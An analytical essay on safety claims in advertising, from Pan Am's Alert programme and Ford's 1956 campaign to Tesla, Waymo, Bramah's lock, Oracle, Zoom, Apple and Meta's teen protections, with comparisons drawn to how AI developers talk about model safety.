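The historian Richard Popp studied American airline advertising from the 1920s to the 1970s in *Commercial pacification*. Airlines kept adding seats, so they constantly needed first-time passengers, many of whom were afraid of flying. According to Gioino's summary, Popp found that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because any of these might make people think of a crash.

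The rule against showing maintenance is the most revealing, since good maintenance makes flying safer. Advertisers apparently feared that even a reassuring picture would remind people of the dangers of flying. They also believed that fear of flying was feminine and a sign of an underdeveloped psyche. That was unfair to nervous passengers, because flying was far more dangerous in the 1930s than it is now.

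Leaving mountains out of a picture is hardly safety-washing, because it makes no claim about safety. Popp's history is better evidence of what advertisers believed than of what sold tickets. Air travel grew enormously over the period, but it also became faster, cheaper and safer, so the growth doesn't show that the advertising worked.

Gioino thinks Anthropic's chief executive should learn from the airlines, because a company that keeps talking about safety implies that its industry is unsafe. Airlines now mostly leave the subject to the briefing before take-off, when passengers have already bought their tickets. Some have turned the briefing into short films and songs.

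### Pan Am's Alert programme

Pan Am broke the taboo in 1986, after terrorist attacks frightened many Americans away from international flights. In April the airline said it would seek approval for a $5 surcharge on transatlantic tickets to help pay for security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$5 on Transatlantic Flights*. In June it launched a programme called Alert. In a signed newspaper advertisement, its chairman promised that the airline would screen passengers, employees, baggage and aircraft "with unrelenting thoroughness". Pan Am also advertised Alert on television and paraded dogs in front of its ticket counters at New York's Kennedy airport.

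The fullest account of what lay behind this comes from the lawsuits over Pan Am Flight 103, which a bomb destroyed over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, killing 270 people. In 1992 a jury found that Pan Am's wilful misconduct had been a substantial factor in the disaster. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one in *In Re Air Disaster at Lockerbie Scotland on December 21, 1988* (1994), and the majority opinion describes Alert as "a misleading public relations ploy".

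The dogs at Kennedy were untrained. The surcharge brought in $18 million a year, which Pan Am put into its general funds. Alert's first president warned senior executives in a memo that the promised programme was not happening and that passengers would ask what they were getting for their money. Alert put on extra guards when federal inspectors visited, and once moved a guard from the front of an aircraft to the back so that inspectors would see a guard in both places.

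A safety claim can become false long after a company makes it, because the company stops doing what it described. This may have happened with one of Pan Am's claims. In September 1986 its vice-chairman wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Pan Am left behind any luggage whose owner missed the plane, as the Detroit Free Press (1986) reported. Pan Am had set up procedures that April to catch unaccompanied bags from connecting flights, but it found them cumbersome and expensive. By July 1988 it was only X-raying those bags in London and Frankfurt, not matching them to passengers. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990) quotes the instruction from headquarters on what to do if a connecting passenger failed to appear and the bag was already on board: "we go!!!!!" Pan Am did not give the regulator the written notice that the rules required, or tell the pilots of Flight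 103 about unaccompanied bags.

The families' lawyers argued that the Lockerbie bomb had been in an unaccompanied bag from a connecting flight. The commission could not say for certain that stricter procedures would have stopped it, but X-rays were a poor substitute for matching bags to passengers because they could not reliably detect the explosive. The X-ray operator in Frankfurt had also started work just seven weeks earlier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *In Re Air Disaster at Lockerbie, Scotland* (1992), he testified that he had received only two to four days of informal training and was not wearing the glasses he needed for fine detail.

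Pan Am denied that Alert was only for show. The Holmes Report's *TV docudrama reopens Pan Am's wounds* (1991) quotes the airline's head of communications as saying that Pan Am had spent far more on security than the surcharge raised. If so, it matters less that the surcharge money went through general funds. Two months before the bombing, a federal inspector had concluded that Pan Am appeared to meet the minimum requirements in Frankfurt, though he thought "the tenuous threads of luck" were helping to hold its system together.

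But Pan Am had advertised much more than minimum compliance. In May 1989, five months after the bombing, inspectors found the other four American airlines in Frankfurt "good" and Pan Am "totally unsatisfactory". That September the head of the regulator met Pan Am's chief executive privately. Pan Am corrected every violation within a week, so it could evidently have done so earlier.

It is hard to tell how many tickets Pan Am sold because of Alert. Sadanand Singh's family said they had relied on the advertisements when they chose Pan Am Flight 73, which gunmen hijacked in Karachi in September 1986, killing about 20 people. In 1994 a jury found that Pan Am had committed wilful misconduct over Alert, but that this had not caused the hijacking. In *Shah v. Pan American World Services, Inc* (1998), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit therefore kept each victim's damages to the treaty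 limit of $75,000. To get more, passengers who had relied on a false promise of security had to show that keeping it would have prevented the harm. This weakens the law's power to deter safety-washing, since a company may pay little for a false promise if the disaster would have happened anyway.

The commission also found some evidence of how travellers react to a direct warning. Two weeks before the Lockerbie bombing, an anonymous caller told the American embassy in Helsinki that someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States. Investigators later concluded that the call was unrelated to the attack. The embassy in Moscow posted the warning for the roughly 2,000 Americans there, who commonly flew home on Pan Am through Frankfurt. The commission found only one person who had changed plans because of it. This evidence is weak because the commission didn't report how many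 of the others were due to fly, but it doesn't suggest that a warning necessarily drives customers away.

Pan Am filed for bankruptcy in January 1991 and stopped flying that December. The Lockerbie bombing contributed, but so did years of losses and the Gulf War, which raised fuel prices and discouraged travel. The airline's story is good evidence that companies should not promise security they don't provide. It is weaker evidence for Gioino's conclusion that they should avoid talking about safety, because nobody knows how a genuine version of Alert would have done.

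### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford's campaign is a better test of whether safety sells, because its cars had real safety features. For its 1956 models, Ford introduced stronger door latches, a steering wheel designed to give way in a crash and a mirror less likely to shatter. Buyers could also order seat belts and a padded dashboard. Ronan (1979) reports in *Seat Belts* that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it to promote safety. Its brochures for dealers compared pictures of crashed Fords and Chevrolets.

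The features seem to have worked. Researchers at Cornell University found that the new latches reduced the number of doors opening in crashes by up to 60% and the steering wheel halved chest injuries. However, Cornell had some connection to the campaign, because the director of its crash research had presented the new models on a television programme that Ford sponsored.

Chevrolet pulled ahead in the winter, and in January 1956 Ford's management ordered its publicists to play down safety. By late summer the advertisements were about styling, horsepower and speed. The industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". The Henry Ford, the museum that holds Ford's advertisements, still says in *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* that selling safety did not increase sales that year.

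That is true of the number of cars, but 1956 was a bad year for the whole industry. Ronan gives these shares of new car registrations.

| Company | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 50.7% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Ford | 30.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Chrysler | 12.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Ford's market share rose slightly, because its factory sales fell by 25.5%, to 1,668,340, while the industry's fell by 26.6%. If Ford's sales had fallen at the industry's rate, it would have sold about 25,000 fewer cars. Some Ford officials claimed that the safety campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected, but that figure depends on how low their expectations were. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, a page for car enthusiasts, likewise finds little evidence for the disaster that historians often describe.

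None of this proves that safety sold cars. Ford changed its advertising partway through the year, so the annual figures cover both campaigns. In surveys, 31% of people at the Chicago motor show who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason, but only 14% of those who bought a 1956 Ford called it their most important motive.

The options are better evidence, because customers had to pay for them. Padding went into 45% of 1956 Fords. Ford announced that one buyer in seven had ordered seat belts, though Ronan elsewhere gives 11.2%, which is closer to one in nine. Demand may have been higher, because Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying 50 a month. By comparison, only 4% of buyers had ordered power steering in its first year, although it cost far more than a seat belt. Ronan concludes that safety was very marketable. The study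 was for the federal agency responsible for road safety, which had reason to welcome that conclusion, but the orders show that a sizeable minority would pay for protection.

Ronan also reports claims by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that General Motors pressed Ford to drop the campaign, arguing that talk of crashes put people off driving. If that was true, General Motors had the most to lose, because it had half the market. Ford could gain from safety advertising by taking customers from Chevrolet, even if the advertising made people a little less keen on cars. The same concern may also help explain why airlines kept quiet about safety, since an airline that boasted of it would have reminded everyone that planes crash.

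### Volvo and independent crash ratings

Volvo built its brand on safety, the claim that Ford had abandoned. It introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent, and its advertising later presented its cars as the safe choice, particularly for families. The brand has lasted for decades, but Volvo remains small, with sales of about 705,000 cars in 2019, roughly 1% of the world market. Many of its customers presumably also liked the styling or comfort, so even this figure overstates how many bought a Volvo for safety.

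Volvo had a reputation for safety, and its cars were relatively safe, but it misled people in a 1990 commercial by presenting a rigged test as proof. In the commercial, a monster truck drove over a row of cars and crushed all of them except a Volvo. The production crew had reinforced the Volvo's roof and weakened the supports of some of the other cars. After the Texas attorney general investigated, Volvo withdrew the commercial, published corrections and paid the state's costs. The company said it had been re-creating a real event.

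Viewers could not easily have checked such a claim. American regulators had begun publishing crash test results for new cars in 1979, but did not simplify them into star ratings until the 1990s. Euro NCAP, a European programme supported by governments and motoring groups, published its first results in February 1997. The Rover 100, a small car whose basic design dated from 1980, received one star. Its sales fell sharply, and Rover stopped making it by the end of the year, probably sooner than it would have without the rating.

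Carmakers complained that Euro NCAP's tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four within months, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five. Published ratings let other companies show that their cars were as safe as a Volvo, which made Volvo's reputation less of an advantage but also easier to check. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models tested received one of the top two ratings, and Volvo's S60 was one of them. Volvo had worked on this type of crash for years before that work could improve a published rating.

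Some carmakers improved mainly what the test measured. The new test struck only the driver's side, so in 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did equally well. An advertisement quoting any of the seven ratings would have been truthful, but it could have misled passengers about their own protection.

Companies can also overstate good results. In 2018 Tesla announced that its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car the American regulator had ever tested. The car had earned five stars in every category, but the regulator called the claim misleading because its frontal ratings cannot be used to compare cars of very different weights. It referred the matter to the Federal Trade Commission.

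### Tesla's names for its driving software

The larger dispute about Tesla concerns software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises. Tesla called its basic system "Autopilot" and sold a more advanced one as "Full Self-Driving Capability", which at one point cost $15,000. It instructed drivers to stay attentive and ready to take over, but the names suggested that they didn't need to. In a 2016 video, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

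The insurers' institute tested the effect of such names in a 2019 survey of more than 2,000 drivers, who saw the names of five systems but not their makers. Asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with no more than 33% for any of the other four. The survey did not measure how owners behave after reading the manual. But in 2024 the federal regulator reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role, and warned that the name could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

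California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over its advertising. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the names were misleading, and it threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward to complain. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the names were harmless, because a driver who trusts the software too much may notice the mistake only in a crash. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and in February 2026 the department decided not to suspend the licence.

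Tesla has also published crash rates. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in use, compared with one for about every 702,000 miles for American drivers overall. But people used Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, with or without the software. If 90% of the miles driven with the software are on motorways, its overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.65. If 30% of ordinary miles are on motorways, the ordinary rate is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2, or 1.55. The software then looks more than twice as safe even though it prevents no crashes. Tesla's cars are also newer than average, and the company counted crashes differently from the national statistics. It later began to publish separate figures for motorways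 and other roads.

The names probably helped Tesla sell the software, though nobody has measured by how much. They also exposed it to lawsuits. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a crash in which a driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and killed a young woman. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Customers had paid for a system that seemed capable, and the lawyers used that impression against Tesla.

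### Waymo's crash figures and recalls

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes comparisons between its crash rate and that of human drivers in the areas where it operates. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo's comparison is much better evidence than Tesla's national one because Waymo tries to match the places and types of road. Waymo also releases its data, so outsiders can check the calculations, though it still chooses the comparison.

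Waymo's figures are far less informative about deaths than about injuries. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of average driving would lead to about 3.2 deaths. If deaths occur independently, a fleet no safer than average would still have at most one death about 17% of the time.

Averages can also hide particular faults. On November 11 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said nobody had been hurt, paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one still had no fix. A car can be safer than a human overall and worse at recognising a closed road, so the recalls do not refute the crash comparison, but a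 rider who sees only the 82% figure would not know about the problem with closed roads.

These problems did not end demand either. Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets in mid-November. In a 2025 survey by the American motoring association AAA, only 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in one. Waymo can grow without persuading the other 87%, but it would lose a great deal if its regular riders stopped believing the figures.

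### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Pan Am and Ford could gain by seeming safe or by keeping quiet about safety, but never by seeming dangerous, because nobody chooses a plane or a car for its risk of crashing. An AI developer, however, may gain from warning about its model if people infer that the model is powerful. That possibility is the first premise of the argument that danger sells.

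Speed makes a car both attractive and dangerous. In 1956, while Ford was advertising door latches, Chevrolet promoted its car's power with the line "the hot one's even hotter" and didn't mention deaths. Chevrolet had little need for a warning to convey that power, because customers could read the horsepower figure and take a test drive. Buyers find it harder to judge an AI model's rarest abilities, so they might learn something from a warning that they wouldn't learn from trying the model, unless they have already seen its benchmark scores.

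AI also often differs from cars in who is at risk. A motorist who pays for a better door latch protects the people in the car, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack usually did not buy the model. Euro NCAP rated pedestrian protection from the start, but for years carmakers did much better at protecting the people inside. In 2009 it made pedestrian protection part of each car's overall rating, so a company could no longer get the top rating while neglecting it. AI customers may likewise pay for guardrails that protect their own data, while leaving the safety of strangers to regulators.

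Tesla is the closest parallel to an AI developer because it also had reason to exaggerate what its software could do. But a self-driving car that drives better is also safer, so Tesla's claims about ability were also claims about safety. A model can get better at finding software flaws without becoming safer. Anthropic could therefore impress customers by announcing that Mythos was too dangerous to release, whereas Tesla's customers would have taken the same announcement about Autopilot to mean only that it did not work.

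## How security, privacy and social media companies present protection

Makers of locks, software and social media have more in common with AI developers than carmakers do. Burglars and hackers study locks and databases for weak points, much as people who write jailbreaks study AI models, whereas crash hazards don't adapt to a car's safety features. Buyers also can't see some kinds of protection. A video call, for example, looks the same whether or not the company that carries it can listen in.

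### The lock in Bramah's window

The London locksmiths Bramah & Co. kept a lock in their Piccadilly shop window for decades, with a notice offering 200 guineas (£210) to anyone who could make a tool to pick it. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition as a salesman for the New York lock company Day & Newell. He often picked competitors' locks to help sell his employer's. According to Gizmodo, he opened a lock by Chubb, another respected English maker, in 25 minutes and then again in seven.

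The Bramah lock was much harder to pick. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, it took Hobbs 51 hours over 16 days, with a large set of specialised tools. A dispute followed over whether he had kept to the conditions, because the notice mentioned one instrument and he had used three or four. Arbitrators ruled that he had picked the lock without damaging it, and Bramah paid.

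Most of Bramah's customers bought simpler locks than the one in its window. *Bramah's 'Challenge Lock'* reports that the window lock had 18 sliders, the parts that a key must push to exactly the right depth, with false notches to mislead a picker. Most of the firm's locks for boxes had four to six sliders. Anyone who bought a box because nobody had opened the famous lock was relying on a test of a much stronger product.

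In the Linda Hall Library's view, Hobbs's difficulty in picking the lock strengthened Bramah's reputation, if anything. This is plausible, because few burglars would have 16 days to pick a lock. But it is a judgement about reputation rather than sales, and the fact that Bramah still makes locks shows only that the company survived.

Day & Newell probably gained more. Its lock won a prize medal at the Exhibition and, according to Gizmodo's popular account, the Bank of England replaced its locks with Day & Newell's after Hobbs's success. Hobbs stayed in London and founded his own lock company. In the mid-1850s the American locksmith Linus Yale Jr. showed how to pick Day & Newell's lock too, but Hobbs's company traded for about another century.

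### Schneier's case against contests

The reasoning behind Bramah's notice is still common. A company offers a prize for breaking its product and, when nobody wins it, concludes that the product is secure. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) gave three reasons why this doesn't follow.

First, the contests are usually unfair. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, but a company running a contest can keep the design secret or set a harder task than a real attacker would face. Second, nobody controls the analysis. Even if a thousand people enter, the company may not know how many were competent, how long they worked or whether they all tried the same thing.

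Schneier's third reason was money. He valued a competent codebreaker's time at a conservative $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize pays for 80 hours, or two weeks, which he thought too short even to dig through the code. A $1 million prize would pay for 8,000 hours, about four years of one person's work. He thought a prize that size started to be interesting, but that most companies couldn't afford it. A 1998 reply on the cypherpunks mailing list added that successful attackers may say nothing, because they can earn more by waiting for the product to go on sale and then using what they have learned.

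Schneier's second objection applies well to Bramah's challenge, because several decades without a winner may mean only that few skilled people tried. Schneier's objection about money applies less well. Hobbs won £210 for 51 hours of work, which was more per hour than a skilled workman then earned in a week, and he stood to gain far more from new customers than from the prize. Anthropic's jailbreak contest, by comparison, paid less than $15 for each hour of attacks.

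Buyers learned more from Hobbs's success in 1851 than from the decades in which nobody had claimed the prize for opening Bramah's best lock. They now knew that an expert with the right tools, and no fear of arrest, could open it in 51 hours.

### Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign

Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, launched the company's "Unbreakable" campaign at the Comdex trade show in November 2001. Slashdot's *Oracle Breakable After All* (2002) records the slogan as "Can't break it. Can't break in." Ellison invited hackers to try to break in, though Oracle offered no prize.

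*Breakable* (Poulsen, 2002) reported in January that David Litchfield, a British security researcher, had discovered at least seven vulnerabilities in Oracle software the previous autumn and that Oracle was working on fixes. Litchfield published the details in February. Redmond Channel Partner's *Security flaws found in Oracle DB app server* (2002) reports that the most serious one could let an outsider read stored data or run commands on the machine without a username or password. Oracle released fixes and workarounds at the same time and said that no customer had reported problems from the flaws. eWeek's *Oracle9i Security Flaws Revealed* noted that the news came during a huge marketing push.

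Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, said the campaign was meant to draw attention to the software's security certifications. Litchfield accepted this explanation, but Schneier did not. He told SecurityFocus (2002) that "unbreakable" has a meaning in English and said, "When they say their software is unbreakable, they're lying."

Schneier was right about the word "unbreakable", but the claim had some substance. In *How to hack unbreakable Oracle servers*, Greene (2002) reports that Litchfield himself said Oracle made the most secure product on the market. Oracle could have advertised that, or its certifications, without misleading anyone. A database administrator would probably have discounted the slogan, but an executive who saw it in a business magazine might have taken it more literally. Oracle's campaign was therefore safety-washing by the definition used here, even if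 the database was more secure than its competitors.

The boast also attracted attackers. iTnews' *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise* reported Davidson's figures for port scans, which check a network for possible ways in. Oracle detected 2,000 a week before the campaign and 30,000 afterwards. Automated attacks were growing across the internet in those years, so the slogan may not account for the whole increase. Davidson still defended the slogan in 2003, arguing that it had pushed the industry to build software that could survive harsh evaluation.

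After Litchfield's discoveries, LinuxSecurity reported that Oracle had admitted to further critical flaws in all of its main products, including two generations of database besides the one it had first called unbreakable. Customers could see from these admissions that the slogan was false, but moving a large company's records to another database is slow and expensive, and Oracle remained one of the biggest suppliers. In 2006 it reused the word for a service called Unbreakable Linux. Oracle evidently didn't think the slogan had done it much harm, though this doesn't show that the slogan had sold any databases.

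### Zoom's encryption

Zoom's claim about its video calls was harder to check. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Zoom had advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" since at least 2016. End-to-end encryption scrambles a conversation so that only the people taking part can read it, not the company carrying it. But Zoom held cryptographic keys that could have let it access its customers' meetings. It also secured some meetings with weaker encryption than it had promised.

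Customers could make many calls on Zoom without noticing that they lacked the end-to-end encryption the company claimed. The claim came under real scrutiny only in March 2020, when the pandemic had made Zoom famous and The Intercept reported that its meetings were not end-to-end encrypted. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab then found that Zoom was using 128-bit keys rather than 256-bit ones. PhoneArena's *Zoom lied about using end-to-end encryption* reported that Zoom's chief product officer admitted to a "discrepancy" between the usual definition of end-to-end encryption and the company's own, but said that Zoom had never intended to deceive anyone.

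Zoom then did much of what it had already claimed to be doing. According to PYMNTS, it began a 90-day programme of repairs and introduced real end-to-end encryption in late October, after first saying that free users would not get it. In November the FTC announced a settlement that required Zoom to run a proper security programme and stop misrepresenting its privacy and security (*FTC requires Zoom to enhance its security practices as part of settlement*, 2020). Two commissioners dissented, and one complained that Zoom didn't have to tell customers that its claims had been false. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the settlement gave customers no compensation.

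Zoom's shares fell 17.4% on the day its settlement with the FTC was announced, but the settlement may have had almost no effect on the price. ITPro's *Zoom settles with the FTC over 'deceptive' encryption claims* notes that good news about a coronavirus vaccine came out the same day and that Netflix, which had also done well in lockdown, fell 8.6%. A vaccine threatened Zoom's business far more than Netflix's, which may explain almost all of the roughly nine-point gap between the two falls. Good Morning America reported that Zoom's shares had risen by more than 400% since January.

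The exposure doesn't seem to have slowed Zoom's growth either. It counted 200 million daily meeting participants in March, when the story broke, and 300 million in April. (Someone who joined three meetings in a day counted three times.) People had few alternatives that worked as well, and most of them probably cared more about seeing their families than about who held the encryption keys, so the false claim may not have won Zoom many of these users. It may have mattered more to clinics and law firms, which have stronger reasons to ask about encryption. Zoom paid $85 million to settle a lawsuit over privacy and security, about 3% of its revenue for the financial year that covered most of 2020.

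### Apple's refusal to help the FBI

Outsiders doubted that Bramah's, Oracle's and Zoom's protection was as strong as the companies said. In Apple's dispute with the FBI, the government complained that the protection was too strong and accused Apple of keeping it that way for publicity.

In December 2015, a couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used, but could not get past its passcode. On February 16, 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI do so. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter to customers opposing the order, arguing that the same software could open other people's phones.

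Three days later, the government filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Apple iPhone Access MOTION to COMPEL* (2016), arguing that Apple's refusal seemed to rest on "its concern for its business model and public brand marketing strategy". The government also accused Apple of mischaracterising the order and misunderstanding the law, according to TechRadar's *DOJ*. In March, prosecutors repeated the charge about marketing, according to Fortune (2016).

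Apple answered on its website that the charge was "absolutely not" true and that it was protecting its customers. An unnamed Apple executive told Reuters (2016) that the government was arguing its case in the media before the company had a chance to respond. The Los Angeles Times (2016) also described the government's 35-page filing as aimed at public opinion as much as at the judge. Each side therefore accused the other of seeking publicity, with some justification.

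Apple had an incentive to refuse because it sold phones partly on their security. It is much less clear that refusing helped Apple commercially, at least at first. In a Pew survey that month, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not. Apple sold about 16% fewer iPhones from January to March than a year earlier. Slower upgrades probably explain most of that fall, but the figures don't show that the refusal attracted many buyers.

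The *New York Times* reported that, before the dispute became public, Apple asked the FBI to file its request under seal, which would have kept it secret, but the government chose to file it openly. This is the most useful evidence of Apple's motive, because a company that mainly wanted publicity would hardly have asked for secrecy. Apple may still have had a business motive, since it would have wanted to avoid becoming known for breaking into its own phones.

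No court decided whether Apple had to comply. In late March the government dropped the case because an outside company had opened the phone, reportedly for about $900,000. That price gives a rough idea of how strong the phone's protection was, as Hobbs's 51 hours did for Bramah's lock. It applies only to that model, which lacked a security chip that newer iPhones had.

Apple later made privacy a central theme of its advertising. In 2019 it put up a huge sign in Las Vegas saying that what happens on an iPhone stays on the iPhone. Its 2016 dispute with the government may well have helped this advertising by giving customers a memorable example of Apple resisting. But the later advertising doesn't show what Cook was thinking during the dispute. Similarly, Claude gained new users after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but that doesn't show why Anthropic refused.

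### Instagram's protections for teenagers

Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024, saying they would give parents "peace of mind that their teens are safe with the right protections in place". The accounts were private by default, limited who could message teens, filtered sensitive material and silenced notifications at night. The announcement came just before a hearing in Congress on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill Meta had lobbied against, so it was probably not aimed only at parents.

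A year later, Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reported on tests of Meta's safety features. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety executive, ran a first round of tests, then worked with the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy to test the features independently. They set up accounts as teenagers, parents and hostile strangers, and checked whether each feature did what Meta had said it would. Of the 53 items listed on Meta's website, the researchers left out four that were not mainly about safety and two they could not test properly.

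| Result | Features | Share of the 47 tested |
|---|---|---|
| No longer available, or ineffective | 30 | 64% |
| Reduced harm, but with notable limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as advertised | 8 | 17% |

Some of the failures were basic. Horwitz, reporting for Reuters, describes an anti-bullying filter that did not react even to the abusive phrases in Meta's own press release about it. Instagram had blocked searches for "skinny thighs", a term associated with eating disorders, but Reuters found the material from a teenager's account by leaving out the space. Horwitz also saw internal documents in which safety staff warned that Meta had not maintained its systems for detecting content about self-harm and eating disorders. The documents show that people inside the company knew of serious faults while it was promoting the features.

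Meta called the findings "dangerously misleading". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, told RTÉ that Meta's own research and other studies showed the safeguards worked.

Meta and its critics could both be partly right. The test gave every feature equal weight, but making accounts private by default might protect more teenagers than 20 minor tools together. Teenagers could then be safer on average even though most of the advertised features failed. The 30 failures include features that Meta had discontinued, which is different from offering a filter that doesn't work, though a parent reading Meta's list would not have known they were gone. The groups behind the report had an interest in the outcome. Fairplay was campaigning for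 the bill, and bereaved parents founded two of the other groups involved. But Reuters confirmed some of the results itself, and Meta could have answered many of the criticisms by publishing figures on how well each feature worked.

On a page about Teen Accounts, Meta cites a survey it commissioned in which 94% of American parents called the accounts helpful. Few parents can tell how often a filter fails, though they can say whether they like the idea of one.

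Other platforms advertise safety in much the same way. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) examined 352 press releases and safety articles that YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Meta published between 2019 and 2024. The companies often described features that they were still testing or offered only in some countries, and seldom gave evidence that a feature reduced harm. YouTube, for instance, said that a new classifier would find and remove twice as many predatory comments, but did not say how many it had been missing. If the old system had caught 5% of them, the new one would still miss 90%, whereas if it had caught 45%, the new one would miss only 10%.

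Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University tested 86 features on the same four platforms in 2026, and 51 failed, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. They counted a feature as a failure if it didn't work, was missing, or was so deep in the settings that a child was unlikely to find it. Some companies might reasonably object to the last criterion, since a hidden feature can still work as described. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* reports that at least half of the features on each platform failed, and that Meta, Snap and YouTube disputed the findings. Engadget corrected its article, which had implied that one Instagram feature was failing when the study had found that it worked as intended.

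### New Mexico's cases against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, after state investigators set up accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual approaches they received. The state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children while its own staff warned that they were not. Lee (2026) reports in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* that jurors considered particular statements by Davis, by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri. Meta replied that it disclosed risks and admitted that some harmful material got past its safeguards. One of its lawyers told the jury that Meta invested in safety because it was right and because "it is good for business".

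In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) reports that the jury counted 75,000 violations, which came to $375 million at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each. In August a judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million.

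The judge also ordered five years of supervised changes, including time limits for users under 18. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that Meta must display banners and information screens explaining its protections, subject to state review. The court's remedy for misleading publicity about safety therefore included new publicity that the state can check. Meta said it would appeal.

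Investors hardly reacted to the August ruling. Meta's shares dipped by about half a percent the next morning, then recovered most of the loss. The company made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so $942 million was less than six days' profit. The Durango Herald reported that the shares had risen 5% in trading after the March verdict. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a gain of $75 billion, or 200 times the penalty the jury had awarded. The award was less than a fifth of what the state wanted, but relief about a sum that small could not explain such a large rise, so investors were probably responding mainly to something else.

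In October, a second New Mexico judge ordered Meta, in a separate case, to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about their privacy and about misinformation and hate speech on the site (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026). Jurors had counted 43,899,720 violations (Hendricks, *'No corporation is too powerful'*, 2026). At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been about $219 billion, but the judge reduced it to roughly $570 each. Interest of 15% a year would add more than $10 million a day until Meta pays.

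Even the reduced penalty is about five months of Meta's 2025 profit, too much for any company to dismiss as a cost of advertising. However, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, report that Meta has strong grounds for asking an appeals court to reduce it further. Both cases concerned misleading statements by the same company in the same state, and the penalties differed so much largely because one jury counted nearly 600 times as many violations as the other. A company considering a doubtful safety claim could hardly predict the size of the penalty it might face.

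### Who gained, and for how long

The companies had very different amounts of time to benefit from their claims before anyone outside put them to a serious test.

| Company | Time before a serious outside test | How well the protection held up | The business afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bramah | Decades | One expert needed 51 hours | Survived, with its reputation largely intact |
| Oracle | About three months | Several serious flaws | Remained a leading supplier and reused the slogan |
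| Zoom | At least four years | Weaker than advertised | Kept growing through 2020 |
| Apple | About six weeks after the court order | Outsiders opened one older model, at great expense | Later built its advertising around privacy |
| Meta | One year for Teen Accounts | 8 of 47 features fully worked | Very profitable, but facing large penalties |

Hobbs, who sold a competing lock, gained most clearly. Among the companies that advertised their own protection, Apple most plausibly gained a lasting benefit, though its sales figures for early 2016 don't show one. Oracle's slogan made the company famous for security but also made it a target. Zoom and Meta may have gained little from their claims, because users joined mainly to talk to people they knew.

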